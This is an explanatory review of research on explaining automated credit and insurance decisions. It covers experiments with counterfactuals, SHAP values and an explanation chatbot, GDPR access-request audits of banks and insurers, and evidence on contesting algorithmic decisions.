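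Philipp Reinhard and three colleagues reviewed 107 experiments on how explanations affect users in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026). They searched 20 leading journals and conferences in information systems and human-computer interaction, then followed up citations. Their tally shows what the experimenters chose to measure:

| Outcome | Studies out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI system | 51 |
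| Acceptance of its advice | 37 |
| Performance on the task | 35 |
| Understanding of the AI system | 19 |
| Understanding of the explanation | 10 |
| Fairness or justice | 9 |
| Recognition of the AI's errors | 7 |

At most 29 studies in the review, or 27% of the sample, tested objective understanding, for example by asking people to predict what the model would do. The true share is probably a good deal lower, because the review's two categories of understanding combine such tests with people's ratings of how well they understood. The review gives no separate figure for the tests.

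Trust is easy to measure with a few ratings, and a company that wants customers to accept its decisions has an interest in increasing it. But more trust in the decision harms an applicant whose file contains a mistake.

### Estimating house prices with a range

Röber and colleagues tested whether people learn more from a counterfactual that gives a range than from one that gives a single value. In Ben's case, the single-value version is that a monthly income of €2,176 would have got him the loan, while the range might be €2,176 to €2,400. The method they used sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature, and the model has to give the different answer everywhere within those limits.

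The researchers recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They estimated the value of Dutch houses with help from a random forest model. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive no explanation, SHAP values, single-value counterfactuals or ranges. The counterfactuals described changes to the house that would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

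In the first 20 rounds, participants saw ten facts about a house, the model's prediction and, if their group received one, an explanation. They estimated the house's value and then learned the true value. The table shows how much smaller each explanation group's errors were than those of the group without explanations, in standard deviations on a transformed scale. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

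| Explanation | Reduction in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 0.164 | Below 0.05 |
| Single values | 0.123 | 0.079 |
| SHAP values | 0.097 | 0.163 |

Of the three kinds of explanation, only ranges had a statistically significant advantage over no explanation, and the gain was small. The three did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment is therefore some evidence that ranges help, but it does not show that they help more than single values, although the paper calls them clearly superior.

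Röber and colleagues overstate their result when they describe smaller errors as better "model understanding". Participants saw the model's prediction while estimating what a house was worth. The model tended to be more accurate than people working alone, so participants could improve simply by moving their estimates closer to its prediction. This may well have happened. In the last part of the experiment, participants chose between making their own estimate and using the model's. People who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, at least when they had all the facts about the house.

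The second set of 20 rounds was a better test of objective understanding. Participants saw only the facts about each house and predicted both the model's output and the true value. No explanation made a significant difference, even though participants had already seen 20 explanations and received another after every answer. If people cannot predict a model after 20 explanations, an applicant is unlikely to learn how a bank's model works from one letter. But predicting the exact price of a house from ten features is harder than judging whether €300 more in monthly income would have been enough for a loan.

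People can learn to predict a model when they see all of it, as those who saw the simple formula did in the New York apartment experiments. The participants who received a single-value counterfactual may have had little to learn from, because by Günther and colleagues' standard it may be uninformative about other cases. Lack of information is a less convincing reason for the results with ranges, which do carry information about other cases, but people apparently could not use it.

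### Deciding on other people's loans

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared counterfactuals with other explanations in lending. They had 288 participants accept or reject other people's loan applications. Most had little experience of loan approval. After eight practice loans with feedback, they decided on eight more, and the AI's recommendation was right for five of these. A sixth of the participants had no AI, and another sixth saw its recommendation, its confidence and its general accuracy. The rest saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: three similar applications, SHAP values, a rule or three counterfactuals.

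Afterwards, participants rated how easy the explanation was to understand on a five-point scale. They rated counterfactuals significantly lower than SHAP values (p = 0.015). The counterfactual group also found the AI's recommendation, confidence and accuracy harder to understand than the group without explanations did, although both groups saw the same information. A confusing explanation may make the information shown with it seem harder to understand.

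These ratings measure perceived understanding, and the participants' decisions suggest the opposite conclusion. In the main test, neither counterfactuals (p = 0.015) nor SHAP values (p = 0.035) significantly improved accuracy at the researchers' strict threshold of p < 0.01. A later, exploratory analysis separated the loans the AI had judged correctly from those it had got wrong. It estimated that counterfactuals had a positive effect on accuracy of 0.87, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the AI was right, both in *log-odds*, a scale for comparing probabilities. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but can confuse people when the AI is right. On the usual reading of such a model, the two numbers add up to nearly zero for loans the AI judged correctly, so almost all the benefit came from loans it had got wrong.

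The explanation with the lowest ratings may have helped people resist bad recommendations. But the researchers found this after the main test, when they looked at many combinations of explanations and outcomes, and some of those are likely to look impressive by chance. Confirming the result would require repeating the experiment with this as its main question.

Cau and Spano also expected explanations to be more useful to people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. They measured it with six questions and split participants at the median into a high and a low group. Among the 192 people who saw explanations, the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.78) and found the decisions about equally difficult (p = 0.47). Both groups said they relied most on the facts about the applicant, then on the explanation, and least on the AI's recommendation and accuracy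 figures.

The study may have been too small to detect a modest difference, and dividing people into only two groups made one harder to detect. Still, its results give banks little reason to write separate letters for keen and reluctant thinkers. Other personal differences may matter more. In the house price experiment, men made larger errors than women and chose the model less often, and nothing else the researchers had recorded explained the gap.

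How much people like counterfactuals also depends on the decision. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, had people choose between different explanations of targeted advertisements and loan decisions. Counterfactuals were unpopular unless they followed a bad outcome, such as a refused loan. This makes sense, because a refused applicant learns from a counterfactual how she could have got the loan, while a successful one learns how she could have been refused. Cau and Spano's participants were in the position of a loan officer, so people who had been refused a loan might have rated counterfactuals higher.

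### The most important feature

Counterfactuals don't rank attributes by importance, although one participant in Cau and Spano's study praised them for showing "which attributes are more important and influential than others". Ben's income had the larger Shapley share, but if the bank had used a different measure of distance, its counterfactual would have mentioned only his debts.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) investigated such misreadings by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviews lasted 70 to 90 minutes and were about a fictional applicant, Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31 from a neural network.

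The participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time. Two were SHAP values and a counterfactual. The other was a set of *individual conditional expectation* curves, which show how Alex's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same. For each explanation, the researchers asked four questions:

- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did a particular feature raise or lower it?
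- If that feature increased, would the score go up or down?
- What could Alex change to get a score of 50?

None of the three explanations contained the answers to all four questions. For example, SHAP values contain the answers to the first two, and a counterfactual contains only the answer to the last. Participants had to say how they reached each answer so that the researchers could see its source.

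People mostly read correctly what an explanation stated. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed. They made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that:

| Explanation | Invented assumption | People out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The features that have to change are the most important ones | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of the change shows whether the current value raised or lowered the score | 4 |
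| SHAP values | A feature's share shows how the score would respond if the feature changed | 4 |
| Curves | The size or shape of a curve shows how important the feature is | 9 |
| Curves | The curve's position at Alex's current value shows whether the feature raised or lowered the score | 6 |
| Curves | Alex's curves also apply to other applicants | 9 |

Misreading SHAP values could lead to bad advice. One participant reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex should increase them. By this logic, the −12.5 next to Ben's debts would mean that he should borrow more. Hardly anyone would conclude that, because people know that lenders dislike debt. But an applicant may not know whether a lender prefers customers with two credit cards or five, so she couldn't use common sense to correct the mistake.

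Assuming that a counterfactual names the most important features could also stop people from contesting a decision. If Ana's letter mentions only her income and she reads it as seven of the nine did, she may never ask for the file that contains the two missed payments.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term they adapt from software engineering. Designers hide how an explanation works to keep it simple, but readers need some of those details to know which conclusions they can safely draw.

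In the next part of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations side by side, so they had the information to answer every question. Most kept relying on the explanation they liked best. One had judged the importance of features from the curves, and when the SHAP values seemed to agree, took this as proof that curves could be read that way. Another could not understand the SHAP values and ignored them.

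The participants then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. This made information easier to find, but people's misreadings often persisted. One person read SHAP values and still believed the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. These interviews suggest that extra explanations, which Sovrano and colleagues had recommended, won't correct a misreading unless readers are also told what they got wrong.

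### A chatbot that corrects the reader

Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. When the reader asks a question, it works out what she wants to know and checks whether the explanation on her screen contains that information. If it does, the chatbot answers from that explanation. Otherwise, it tells her why the information isn't there and shows her an explanation that contains it. For instance, if Ben asked whether income was the main reason for his refusal, the Navigator would tell him that he can't learn this from a counterfactual, and show him SHAP values.

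A language model interprets the questions and words the replies, while separate software calculates the explanations by running the usual methods on the scoring model. The researchers also give the language model notes on what each method can and cannot show. This setup reduces the risk that the language model will make up figures or invent a meaning for them.

The researchers tested the Navigator online with 316 people. Each participant saw either SHAP values or curves for two applicants. Some had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Others had to ask at least five questions about each applicant, using either the full Navigator or a restricted version that pointed out an explanation's limits but never offered another explanation.

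Everybody then took a test without a chatbot, on two new applicants. Four of the ten questions had an answer in the explanation. For the other six, the right choice was "cannot tell from this explanation", an option that appeared with every question. The percentages are correct answers:

| Questions | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from SHAP values | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
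| Not answerable from SHAP values | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Not answerable from the curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full Navigator raised accuracy on answerable questions about curves by 13.4 percentage points. The gains on unanswerable questions were much larger, and the full version did significantly better than the restricted one. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people see the limits of the original explanation more clearly when they also see one that answers the question. This fits research on correcting misconceptions, which finds that people revise a false belief more readily if they also learn what to believe instead.

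The chatbot groups also got more of the answerable questions right, so their gains did not come just from choosing "cannot tell" more often, which would have produced more wrong answers to those questions if done indiscriminately. Some of the improvement may come from extra time and attention, because these groups spent six or seven minutes asking questions while the others only looked at the explanations. A group with an ordinary chatbot would have helped to separate this from the effect of correcting people, but the online experiment did not include one. The test came immediately after the conversations, so nobody knows how much people would have remembered when they next applied for credit.

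The researchers also marked answers strictly. Suppose SHAP values show that a low rate of on-time payments reduced somebody's score, and participants are asked whether a higher rate would raise it. Someone who says it would is probably right about the model, but the researchers would mark the answer wrong because SHAP values alone don't establish it. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have been sensible guesses about lending, although such guesses can fail when the model is complex, as they would have for the woman saving up $14,000.

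The Navigator more than doubled the share of correct answers to unanswerable questions, but participants' ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not change significantly. The restricted chatbot made people rate SHAP values as less detailed, presumably because it kept pointing out what was missing.

The Navigator gives readers only the limits that bear on their question. Xuan and colleagues decided against listing every limit in advance, roughly what an explanation card would do, because they feared this would overload people, though they did not test this. They also left counterfactuals out of the online experiment, so it is still unknown whether the Navigator can correct the belief about counterfactuals that seven of the nine interviewees held.

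The conversations are useful evidence about what people want to know. In 77.5% of their questions, people asked for something the explanation on the screen could not provide. Among people shown SHAP values, the most common of these questions was about what the applicant should change. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the questions.

### Perceived justice

Earlier researchers were often more interested in whether people found an explained decision fair. The best-known example is Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused somebody a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, froze a bank account, or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight. They compared four styles of explanation:

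- the influence of each feature on the decision
- how far each feature would have to change for a different result, which resembles a counterfactual
- a similar case from the past
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation

In the laboratory, 19 people thought aloud while they read 15 cases. Several objected to judging anyone by other people's behaviour, and the paper's title comes from one of them. Participants also filled gaps in the explanations with their own assumptions, much as Xuan and colleagues' interviewees did eight years later. After reading about a driver who sometimes exceeded the speed limit, one participant inferred that the insurer's rule was to obey all laws. Another took the precise figures in some explanations as a sign that the computer used arbitrary cut-offs.

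Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each saw 12 cases, all with the same style of explanation or with none. The style made little difference to how fair they considered the decisions. In the second, 65 people saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each of which explained its decision in a different style. They considered decisions explained by a similar past case less fair than those explained by the changes that would have altered the result.

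A refused applicant usually receives one letter in one style, so the first experiment is closer to her situation. It suggests that switching between these styles would do little to make a bank's refusal seem fairer. Binns and colleagues point out that someone who applies to several lenders might notice the differences.

Participants who said they understood how a decision was made were somewhat more likely to call the process fair (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would mean that the two ratings always rose together). But there were exceptions, such as the participant who called one decision "not fair at all really, but it's understandable". The researchers had written the explanations themselves, with no model behind them, so they could not check whether participants' sense of understanding was justified. The results therefore cover only perceived understanding and perceived justice, and an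 applicant can consider a refusal fair even when the bank has based it on somebody else's debts.

### Applicants with something at stake

Ana differs from everyone in these studies because she wants the money, the data are about her, and she can complain. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had nothing at stake and could not ask for a human review. The people estimating house prices had no personal stake in the houses, and earned £1.50 and a chance to win a £50 gift card.

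A prediction task can show whether one kind of explanation teaches people more about a model than another, because the researchers assign explanations at random and know the right answers. But it measures average performance over many cases, and applicants need only a few predictions about themselves. Ben wants to know whether paying off €5,000 would be enough. He might work that out from a letter even if he would do badly at predicting 20 strangers' scores, and he has more reason to concentrate than a study participant. Röber and colleagues' result therefore casts doubt on whether applicants learn how a model works from counterfactuals, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can use a counterfactual to plan their next application.

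Researchers can use think-aloud sessions and interviews to find mistakes they hadn't thought to put in a questionnaire, and to learn the reasoning behind them. These methods can't show how common the mistakes are, since seven out of nine volunteers might be five or nine in the next group. The interviewer's questions may also cause some of the mistakes. When a researcher asks for the three most important features, it is natural to assume that the explanation contains them, but someone reading a letter at home may never ask that question. This is less of a worry in the online experiment, at least for SHAP values and curves, because participants could always choose "cannot tell" and most of those without a chatbot still drew conclusions the explanation didn't support.

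Having something at stake could also hurt Ana's understanding. She may be upset, short of time, or so keen to get the loan that she reads a description of one past decision as a promise about the next.

Psychologists who study justice often survey people who have been through real decisions, and a lender could do the same. It could call refused applicants a week after sending the letter, ask what they think counted against them and what they plan to do about it, and compare their answers with their files.

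## What organisations send when people ask

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote or chose the explanations and wanted people to be able to use them. A bank or an insurer answering a customer may care more about protecting its formula or closing the enquiry. To find out what such organisations send, several groups of researchers have made GDPR requests as ordinary customers and kept the replies.

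### One hundred replies about algorithms

In *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, Wulf and Seizov (2022) asked 100 organisations operating in Germany how they used AI, algorithms and automated decisions on the person asking. The researchers or their colleagues already had a relationship with each organisation, such as an account or a past purchase. The sample included 21 online shops, 15 financial companies, nine public bodies and six insurers.

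Of the 100 organisations, 64 provided the information after the first message and 21 after a reminder or a clarification. The other 15 answered only after an exchange of four to eight messages. Half of the final answers came within 12 days, but the slowest took 112.

The typical personal reply was short, with a median of 272 words. But nearly all replies also referred to a privacy policy, and with this included the average disclosure ran to 2,379 words. One German online newspaper sent more than 19,000. The researchers judged the replies as follows:

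| Feature of the reply | Replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Addressed the specific questions | 46 |
| Was a standard GDPR response | 22 |
| Copied or pointed to a privacy policy | 32 |
| Was clearly worded | 50 |
| Met the GDPR's standard for clarity and content | 57 |
| Fully explained the organisation's use of AI | 18 |
| Contained none of the customer's personal data | 65 |

Only 18 replies fully explained the use of AI, but 57 met the legal standard. This is partly because 31 organisations said they took no automated decisions, and a short denial can be a complete answer. Even so, at least eight of the 57 must have left something unexplained. Wulf and Seizov considered the GDPR's standard lax and applied it leniently.

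Some of the denials are also doubtful. The sample included eight airlines and a frequent-flyer programme, which presumably work in similar ways. British Airways and Delta reported no automated processing, but Ryanair described an algorithm that assigns seats to keep the aircraft balanced, and Lufthansa mentioned checks for creditworthiness and stolen cards. All nine websites used cookies, but only three replies listed them. Wulf and Seizov suspect that organisations often use more automation than they report, mainly because nobody has told them what counts as automation.

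The replies about credit are closest to Ana's situation. Of the 22 organisations that said they checked creditworthiness automatically, 12 gave no details of the method and nine said little more than that it was a mathematical and statistical procedure. Only the online shop Mister Spex named both its method and its inputs. It applied logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to the customer's address and past payment behaviour. Ana would not have learned even from this reply that her file contained two missed payments.

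Several companies in this field justified their silence by citing a 2014 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret. That defence became weaker when the CJEU ruled out blanket secrecy in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

These figures cover only organisations that eventually answered. Facebook never replied, and the researchers do not report how many others ignored them, so the study cannot show how often requests go unanswered. The researchers had not been refused anything and asked about the use of AI in general. An organisation might answer more carefully if a customer asked about a particular decision. Wulf and Seizov also judged the wording themselves, using criteria they had published earlier, and did not test whether customers understood it.

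### What people say they want to be told

Wulf and Seizov also surveyed 835 British people online about how much they wanted to know when a business used an algorithm to make decisions about them:

| Preferred amount of information | Share |
|---|---|
| Only that an algorithm is in use | 21% |
| That, and its basic logic | 20% |
| That, its basic logic and the personal data it uses | 44% |
| All of this and the programming code | 15% |

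Fifty-nine per cent wanted to know which personal data the algorithm used, which is the information most likely to help someone find a mistake. But 65 of the 100 replies contained no personal data, though the researchers had not asked for a full copy of their data.

The survey shows what people choose when they lose nothing by asking for more information. It does not show that they would read it, and probably few of the 15% who asked for the code could have used it. The same people seemed much less interested when they described what they had done in the past. 77% had never felt the need to ask a company about their data, and 13% did not know they could. Of the remaining 10%, about 84 people, roughly seven in ten were satisfied with the answer. At best, their satisfaction measures whether they thought they understood the answer, and most of them had probably asked about their data in general.

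Of the respondents, 56% did not know whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them, which makes it hard to know when to ask for an explanation. When asked about human review, 45% wanted a person to check every automated decision, 30% every decision that harmed the customer, and 21% only those that a customer complained about. Only 4% wanted no human review.

### How insurers explain a premium

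People might get a better answer if they ask a narrower question. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had customers ask seven Swedish insurers, which together held 90–95% of the market, how they set home insurance prices. Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) then added 19 insurers from Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Poland, for a total of 26.

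The customers were volunteers, mostly colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers. Each sent a short letter that cited the relevant part of Article 15 and asked the insurer to explain, in mathematical formulas or in words, how it had determined the premium. The researchers used only one customer per insurer, because a company that received several identical letters might have realised it was being studied.

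Two insurers never replied, and three replied without naming anything that affected the price. The other 21 named at least one factor, most often the customer's address. None gave a complete account, and by the researchers' count only four explained how any factor affected the price. One Danish insurer, for example, wrote that it charged less in neighbourhoods with few burglaries.

The researchers reproduce one Swedish insurer's reply as typical. The insurer wrote that it considered where the customer lived, the number and ages of people in the household, how long the customer had been insured there and how many claims there had been. It explained that insurance spreads risk over a group, and said it had no obligation to reveal its formulas. The letter is friendly and easy to follow, but the customer could not tell from it how many claims the insurer had on record for her or what they had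 cost her.

By contrast, another Danish insurer listed the data it had used, including two people in the household and a hard roof, and the exact discounts it had applied, but described neither its process nor its logic. A customer who lived alone would have seen immediately that the household size was wrong. The reply was among the worst at explaining a pricing model, but it may have been the most useful for contesting a decision.

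None of the 26 insurers gave a counterfactual explanation, a type the CJEU later recommended.

Several insurers denied that they had taken an automated decision. A Finnish company argued that a price is an offer, not a decision, and a Polish one said that its automated system had only an "auxiliary" function. They may have been right in law. The duty to explain the logic covers at least the decisions described in Article 22, and may extend further, depending on how one reads a long and awkward sentence. Dexe and colleagues compared five language versions, all with equal legal force, and found that the Swedish, Polish and Finnish ones suggest a wider duty than the English one.

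The law is so unclear that the researchers could confidently identify only three insurers that had broken it, two that never replied and a Swedish one that took too long. Even the delays are open to interpretation, since the earlier paper counted at least three of the Swedish replies as late. Some of the other insurers may have told their customers more than the law required.

### Watching customers ask

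Neither of these studies recorded what customers thought of the replies. In spring 2021, another group of researchers watched 12 customers of German household insurers make a similar request, then met them again to read the replies with them. The participants, aged 24 to 72, thought aloud as they searched their insurers' websites. None was an expert in data protection, computing or insurance.

Many people got stuck before writing their request. The link to the data protection page was at the bottom of the homepage, but most people looked near the top or clicked on "customer portal" or the name of their policy. Others tried the contact page, which never listed the data protection officer. One insurer had put customers' rights in small print in a PDF several pages long. People used to searching websites found the page faster, though one typed "data protection" into her insurer's search box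 and still did not reach it.

The insurer that made the rights easiest to find, listing them in short bullet points, was also the only one that never answered. When the customer telephoned after two months, he learned that no employee read emails sent to the address given for data protection requests. He wrote again to the main address and had still heard nothing when the study ended.

Nine of the 11 insurers answered within the one-month legal limit, and one took more than four months. The replies ranged from three sentences to six pages. One insurer sent a form asking for consent to advertising. Two cited trade secrets. Another referred its customer to Article 10 of the German insurance industry's code of conduct. She had to find the code herself, and the article states only that insurers calculate risks from statistics and experience.

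Customers who received evasive replies were more uncertain than before they asked. The search had already lowered their expectations, and one man predicted the answer would be as full of small print as the website. Several thought the insurers were doing the legal minimum and leaving the work to them. The researchers doubted the customers would have persisted outside a study.

The best reply listed everything the insurer had used to calculate the premium, with figures and percentages for how much some factors counted. The customer could use it to work out what she might change to pay less, but she couldn't compare it with another insurer's list because no other insurer sent one.

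Another insurer misread the request and sent the customer all the personal data it held about them, without mentioning automated decisions. The researchers counted this as a failure, and it did fail to answer the question. But if Ana had sent the same request to her bank and the bank had misread it in the same way, she would have seen the two missed payments.

### What a few replies can establish

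One German insurer gave the weights of its factors in a letter its customer could use, so other insurers cannot easily claim that they are unable to do the same. A right can also fail for reasons unrelated to algorithms, as it did in one case where nobody read the mailbox.

Small samples are much worse at showing how common something is. Even if Wulf and Seizov had drawn their 100 organisations at random, the 32 that relied on a privacy policy would suggest only that the true share was between about 23% and 41%. They instead chose organisations that they and their colleagues already used, so the likely error can't be calculated. They call their results exploratory for this reason.

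A different weakness of the Swedish insurance study is that each company answered only one customer. The seven companies covered almost the whole market, so it hardly matters how the researchers chose them. Dexe and colleagues point out that one customer is as good as any other if a company treats them all alike. The German study gives some reason to doubt that companies do. Two of its participants had the same insurer and sent it the same letter. One received a list of factors. The other also learned that the insurer set a charge for each risk according to the area, multiplied it by the floor space, deducted discounts and added tax.

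The volunteers in all these studies probably received better answers than most people would. Their letters cited the law, and researchers encouraged them when a company stalled. One German participant suspected that the insurer would try harder because the letter looked professional.

### Audits since then

Researchers sent all these requests several years before the CJEU's ruling of February 2025, so the replies show how organisations behaved when they could still doubt that a right to an explanation existed. Data protection authorities had a similar impression at the time. *The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) reports a survey in which seven of the ten authorities that answered the question said organisations did not generally describe how their algorithms worked. All 12 that answered another question said people did receive the data they had supplied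 themselves. These were the authorities' own assessments, though, and nine of the 21 that returned the survey left this whole group of questions blank.

Two larger reviews have appeared since, but both cover access to personal data in general. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, collected questionnaires from 1,185 organisations during 2024. About two-thirds of the 30 participating authorities rated compliance as average to high, according to the EDPB's *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025). Several nonetheless found that organisations sent standard information or just pointed to their privacy policies, as 32 of Wulf and Seizov's organisations had done. The board objected that this leaves people to guess which parts apply to them. The authorities relied mostly on what organisations wrote about themselves, so the results are probably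 too favourable.

noyb reached a much harsher conclusion from its own files. Its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) covers 121 access requests made since 2018, with no more than two per company. Only 16.5% received a satisfactory answer, 53.7% received an incomplete one, and almost 30% received none. These requests all relate to cases that noyb pursued, and an organisation that brings complaints has little reason to pursue companies that answer properly. noyb also published the figures while campaigning against a proposal to narrow the right of access. The figures are good evidence that large companies can ignore the law for years, but weak evidence about the average request.

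Nobody appears to have repeated the requests about algorithms since the ruling. Repeating them would be cheap, and until someone does, there is no way to know whether banks and insurers explain their decisions better now than they did in 2021.

### American refusal notices

American lenders have been sending adverse action notices since the 1970s. In a document reproduced by Justia (2024), federal regulators described the notices as an educational tool that helps consumers understand a creditor's reasons, improve their credit and "rectify mistakes". There is very little evidence on whether the notices do any of this. No study like the European ones seems to have collected a sample of real notices, judged how specific the reasons were and followed what the recipients did next.

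The available evidence is mostly surveys by companies with something to sell. In 2014 the credit scoring company VantageScore surveyed lenders about their explanations. CNN Money (2014) reported that almost half said the lack of clear communication frustrated customers, and a third thought clearer and simpler language would help. Only 10% translated the explanations into Spanish. These are lenders' opinions about their customers, and VantageScore was promoting a website that translated its reason codes, the standard phrases lenders use in the notices. VantageScore has since conceded that the wording of the codes was previously not "terribly consumer-friendly" and says it has improved them, but it offers no test of whether people understand the new ones.

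A larger but less direct source is PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions*, a survey of 2,199 American credit card holders. In it, 63% said they did not clearly understand decisions about their credit limits. A third thought at least one decision in the past three years had been unfair, as did nearly 60% of borrowers with poor credit. But many of these people had never received a notice. About four in ten had their limit raised in the past year, often without asking, and the law does not require lenders to explain an increase. The survey also measured only whether people thought they understood the decisions.

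Whether recipients act on the notices is even less clear. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, a consumer refused because of a credit report has 60 days to obtain more details and correct any errors. To judge how well this works, one would need to know how many people ask for their report, how many find a mistake and how many then get the loan. If the lender has left out the reasons, as the CFPB's commentary allows, the applicant must also ask for those, and it would be useful to know how many never do.

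### When people take the dispute further

If a reply doesn't settle the matter, a person can complain to an authority or go to court. In *Beyond Explanation*, the independent researcher Matthew Stewart analyses 168 such disputes over algorithmic decisions, from 19 countries and dating from 2012 to 2025. They concern matters such as jobs, credit, housing, benefits and criminal sentences. Stewart compares the outcomes by how much evidence the challengers had obtained.

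Access was "full" if they had the input data, the system's outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases. It was "partial" if they had only the outputs or could infer a pattern from overall figures, and "none" if the system remained opaque throughout.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

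Among the resolved cases, challengers with some evidence won 93% of the time, and those with none won 9%. All six challenges that failed with full access were against online platforms, which American law largely protects from liability for what their users post. The only challenge that succeeded without evidence was in California in 2021, when public outcry and pressure from legislators led the state to reverse a mass lockout of benefit claimants.

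Stewart also rated the organisations' explanations. Among challengers with evidence, 34 of the 36 who had received a detailed explanation succeeded, and so did 33 of the 35 who had received none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. If this pattern held generally, it would be a serious problem for laws that rely on explanations, since a better explanation would make no difference to whether a challenge succeeded.

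However, the way Stewart found the cases makes a high success rate almost inevitable for challengers who had evidence. Some cases came from sifting about 800 search results from legal databases, and others came from journalists, academic surveys and campaign groups. Stewart also included American regulators' enforcement actions, but only if they ended in a consent decree, a formal finding or a settlement of more than $50,000. The study counts nearly all of these outcomes as successes. Regulators can also demand evidence that a private person cannot. In all 85 resolved cases brought by government agencies or well-funded public interest groups, the challengers had access to evidence.

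The definition of partial access adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart coded access as partial if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as none if they made only general claims. People with a specific claim usually have a stronger case anyway. A fairer comparison would leave out the agencies and the platforms. Among cases run by private lawyers, all 17 with evidence succeeded, compared with one of the eight without. The difference is still large, but lawyers tend to turn down clients whose claims they cannot prove, and eight cases is a very small sample.

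The data also have smaller faults. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and recoding 50 of them two weeks later gave the same result on access to evidence in 94%. One table lists ten failed cases without evidence and another lists 12. More than half of the cases without evidence were unresolved, so the 9% would change considerably if a few of them were eventually won.

Stewart accepts that selection explains much of the pattern and does not claim that people would win if they were given evidence. The individual cases are more persuasive than the percentages. In 2023 an American agency obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software had rejected older applicants. The agency could prove this because it could compare many applicants' results. In 2016 a defendant, Loomis, objected to the use of the scoring tool COMPAS in his sentencing. He could not check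 how the tool had weighed his data or compare his score with other people's, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use.

### A right to test the decision

Stewart concludes that people need *evidentiary rights*, meaning rights to check the data behind a decision, compare their treatment with that of similar people and test how the system responds to changes. Huang and Grote had proposed letting people ask a model a limited number of their own questions, and Stewart sets out in more detail how this might work.

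After an unfavourable decision, a person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. She could enter up to 50 altered versions of her application and see the scores, but not the model itself. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the original decision and keep records for three years. She would have grounds for an appeal if a change that should not matter reversed the decision or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. Close to the cut-off, five points would be enough. The organisation would then have to justify the difference, and an independent person would decide the appeal.

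In Stewart's invented example, an employer's software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. When she changes her name instead, it rises to 0.58. She finds out both facts without a lawyer, and an ordinary rejection letter would not have mentioned either.

Nobody has tried this with real applicants, and Stewart presents the numerical limits as starting points for regulators to adjust. People may disagree about which changes should not matter. An employer could argue that "25 years' experience" is more informative than "extensive experience". A dishonest company might program its system to behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with exhaust emissions, so Stewart proposes that regulators check without warning.

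Maria also needed to suspect her age before she could test it. Wulf and Seizov's survey suggests that many people would not get that far, since more than half of respondents did not know whether an algorithm had ever made a decision about them. Like Ben, somebody with a wrong entry in her file would have to see the data before she knew what to change. Even if the test showed that Ana would have got the loan without the two missed payments, she would still need documents from the card company to persuade the bank or the credit agency that the card was never hers.

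## Whether plain language produces understanding

Wulf and Seizov collected 100 replies from organisations and judged only half to be clearly worded. Plainer writing is the obvious remedy, and legislators seem to expect it to work, since most of the European duties to explain call for clear or intelligible language. Few researchers have tested whether plainer wording helps people understand letters refusing credit. There is much more evidence on older duties to inform customers, such as those covering privacy notices, contract terms and mortgage papers.

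### Notices that hardly anyone reads

Plain wording can help only people who read it. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. Opening the agreement took almost no effort, so Bakos and colleagues think the main obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding it. Applicants are probably more likely to read a refusal letter, because it is short and they are waiting for it.

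In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) ran an experiment that looked like an online survey for research on sexually transmitted diseases, with intimate questions about risky behaviour. Everyone except a control group, which saw a blank screen, saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy. The versions followed the usual advice on clear writing to different degrees. One had clear titles, concrete examples, active language, good organisation and a readable font, while another had none of these.

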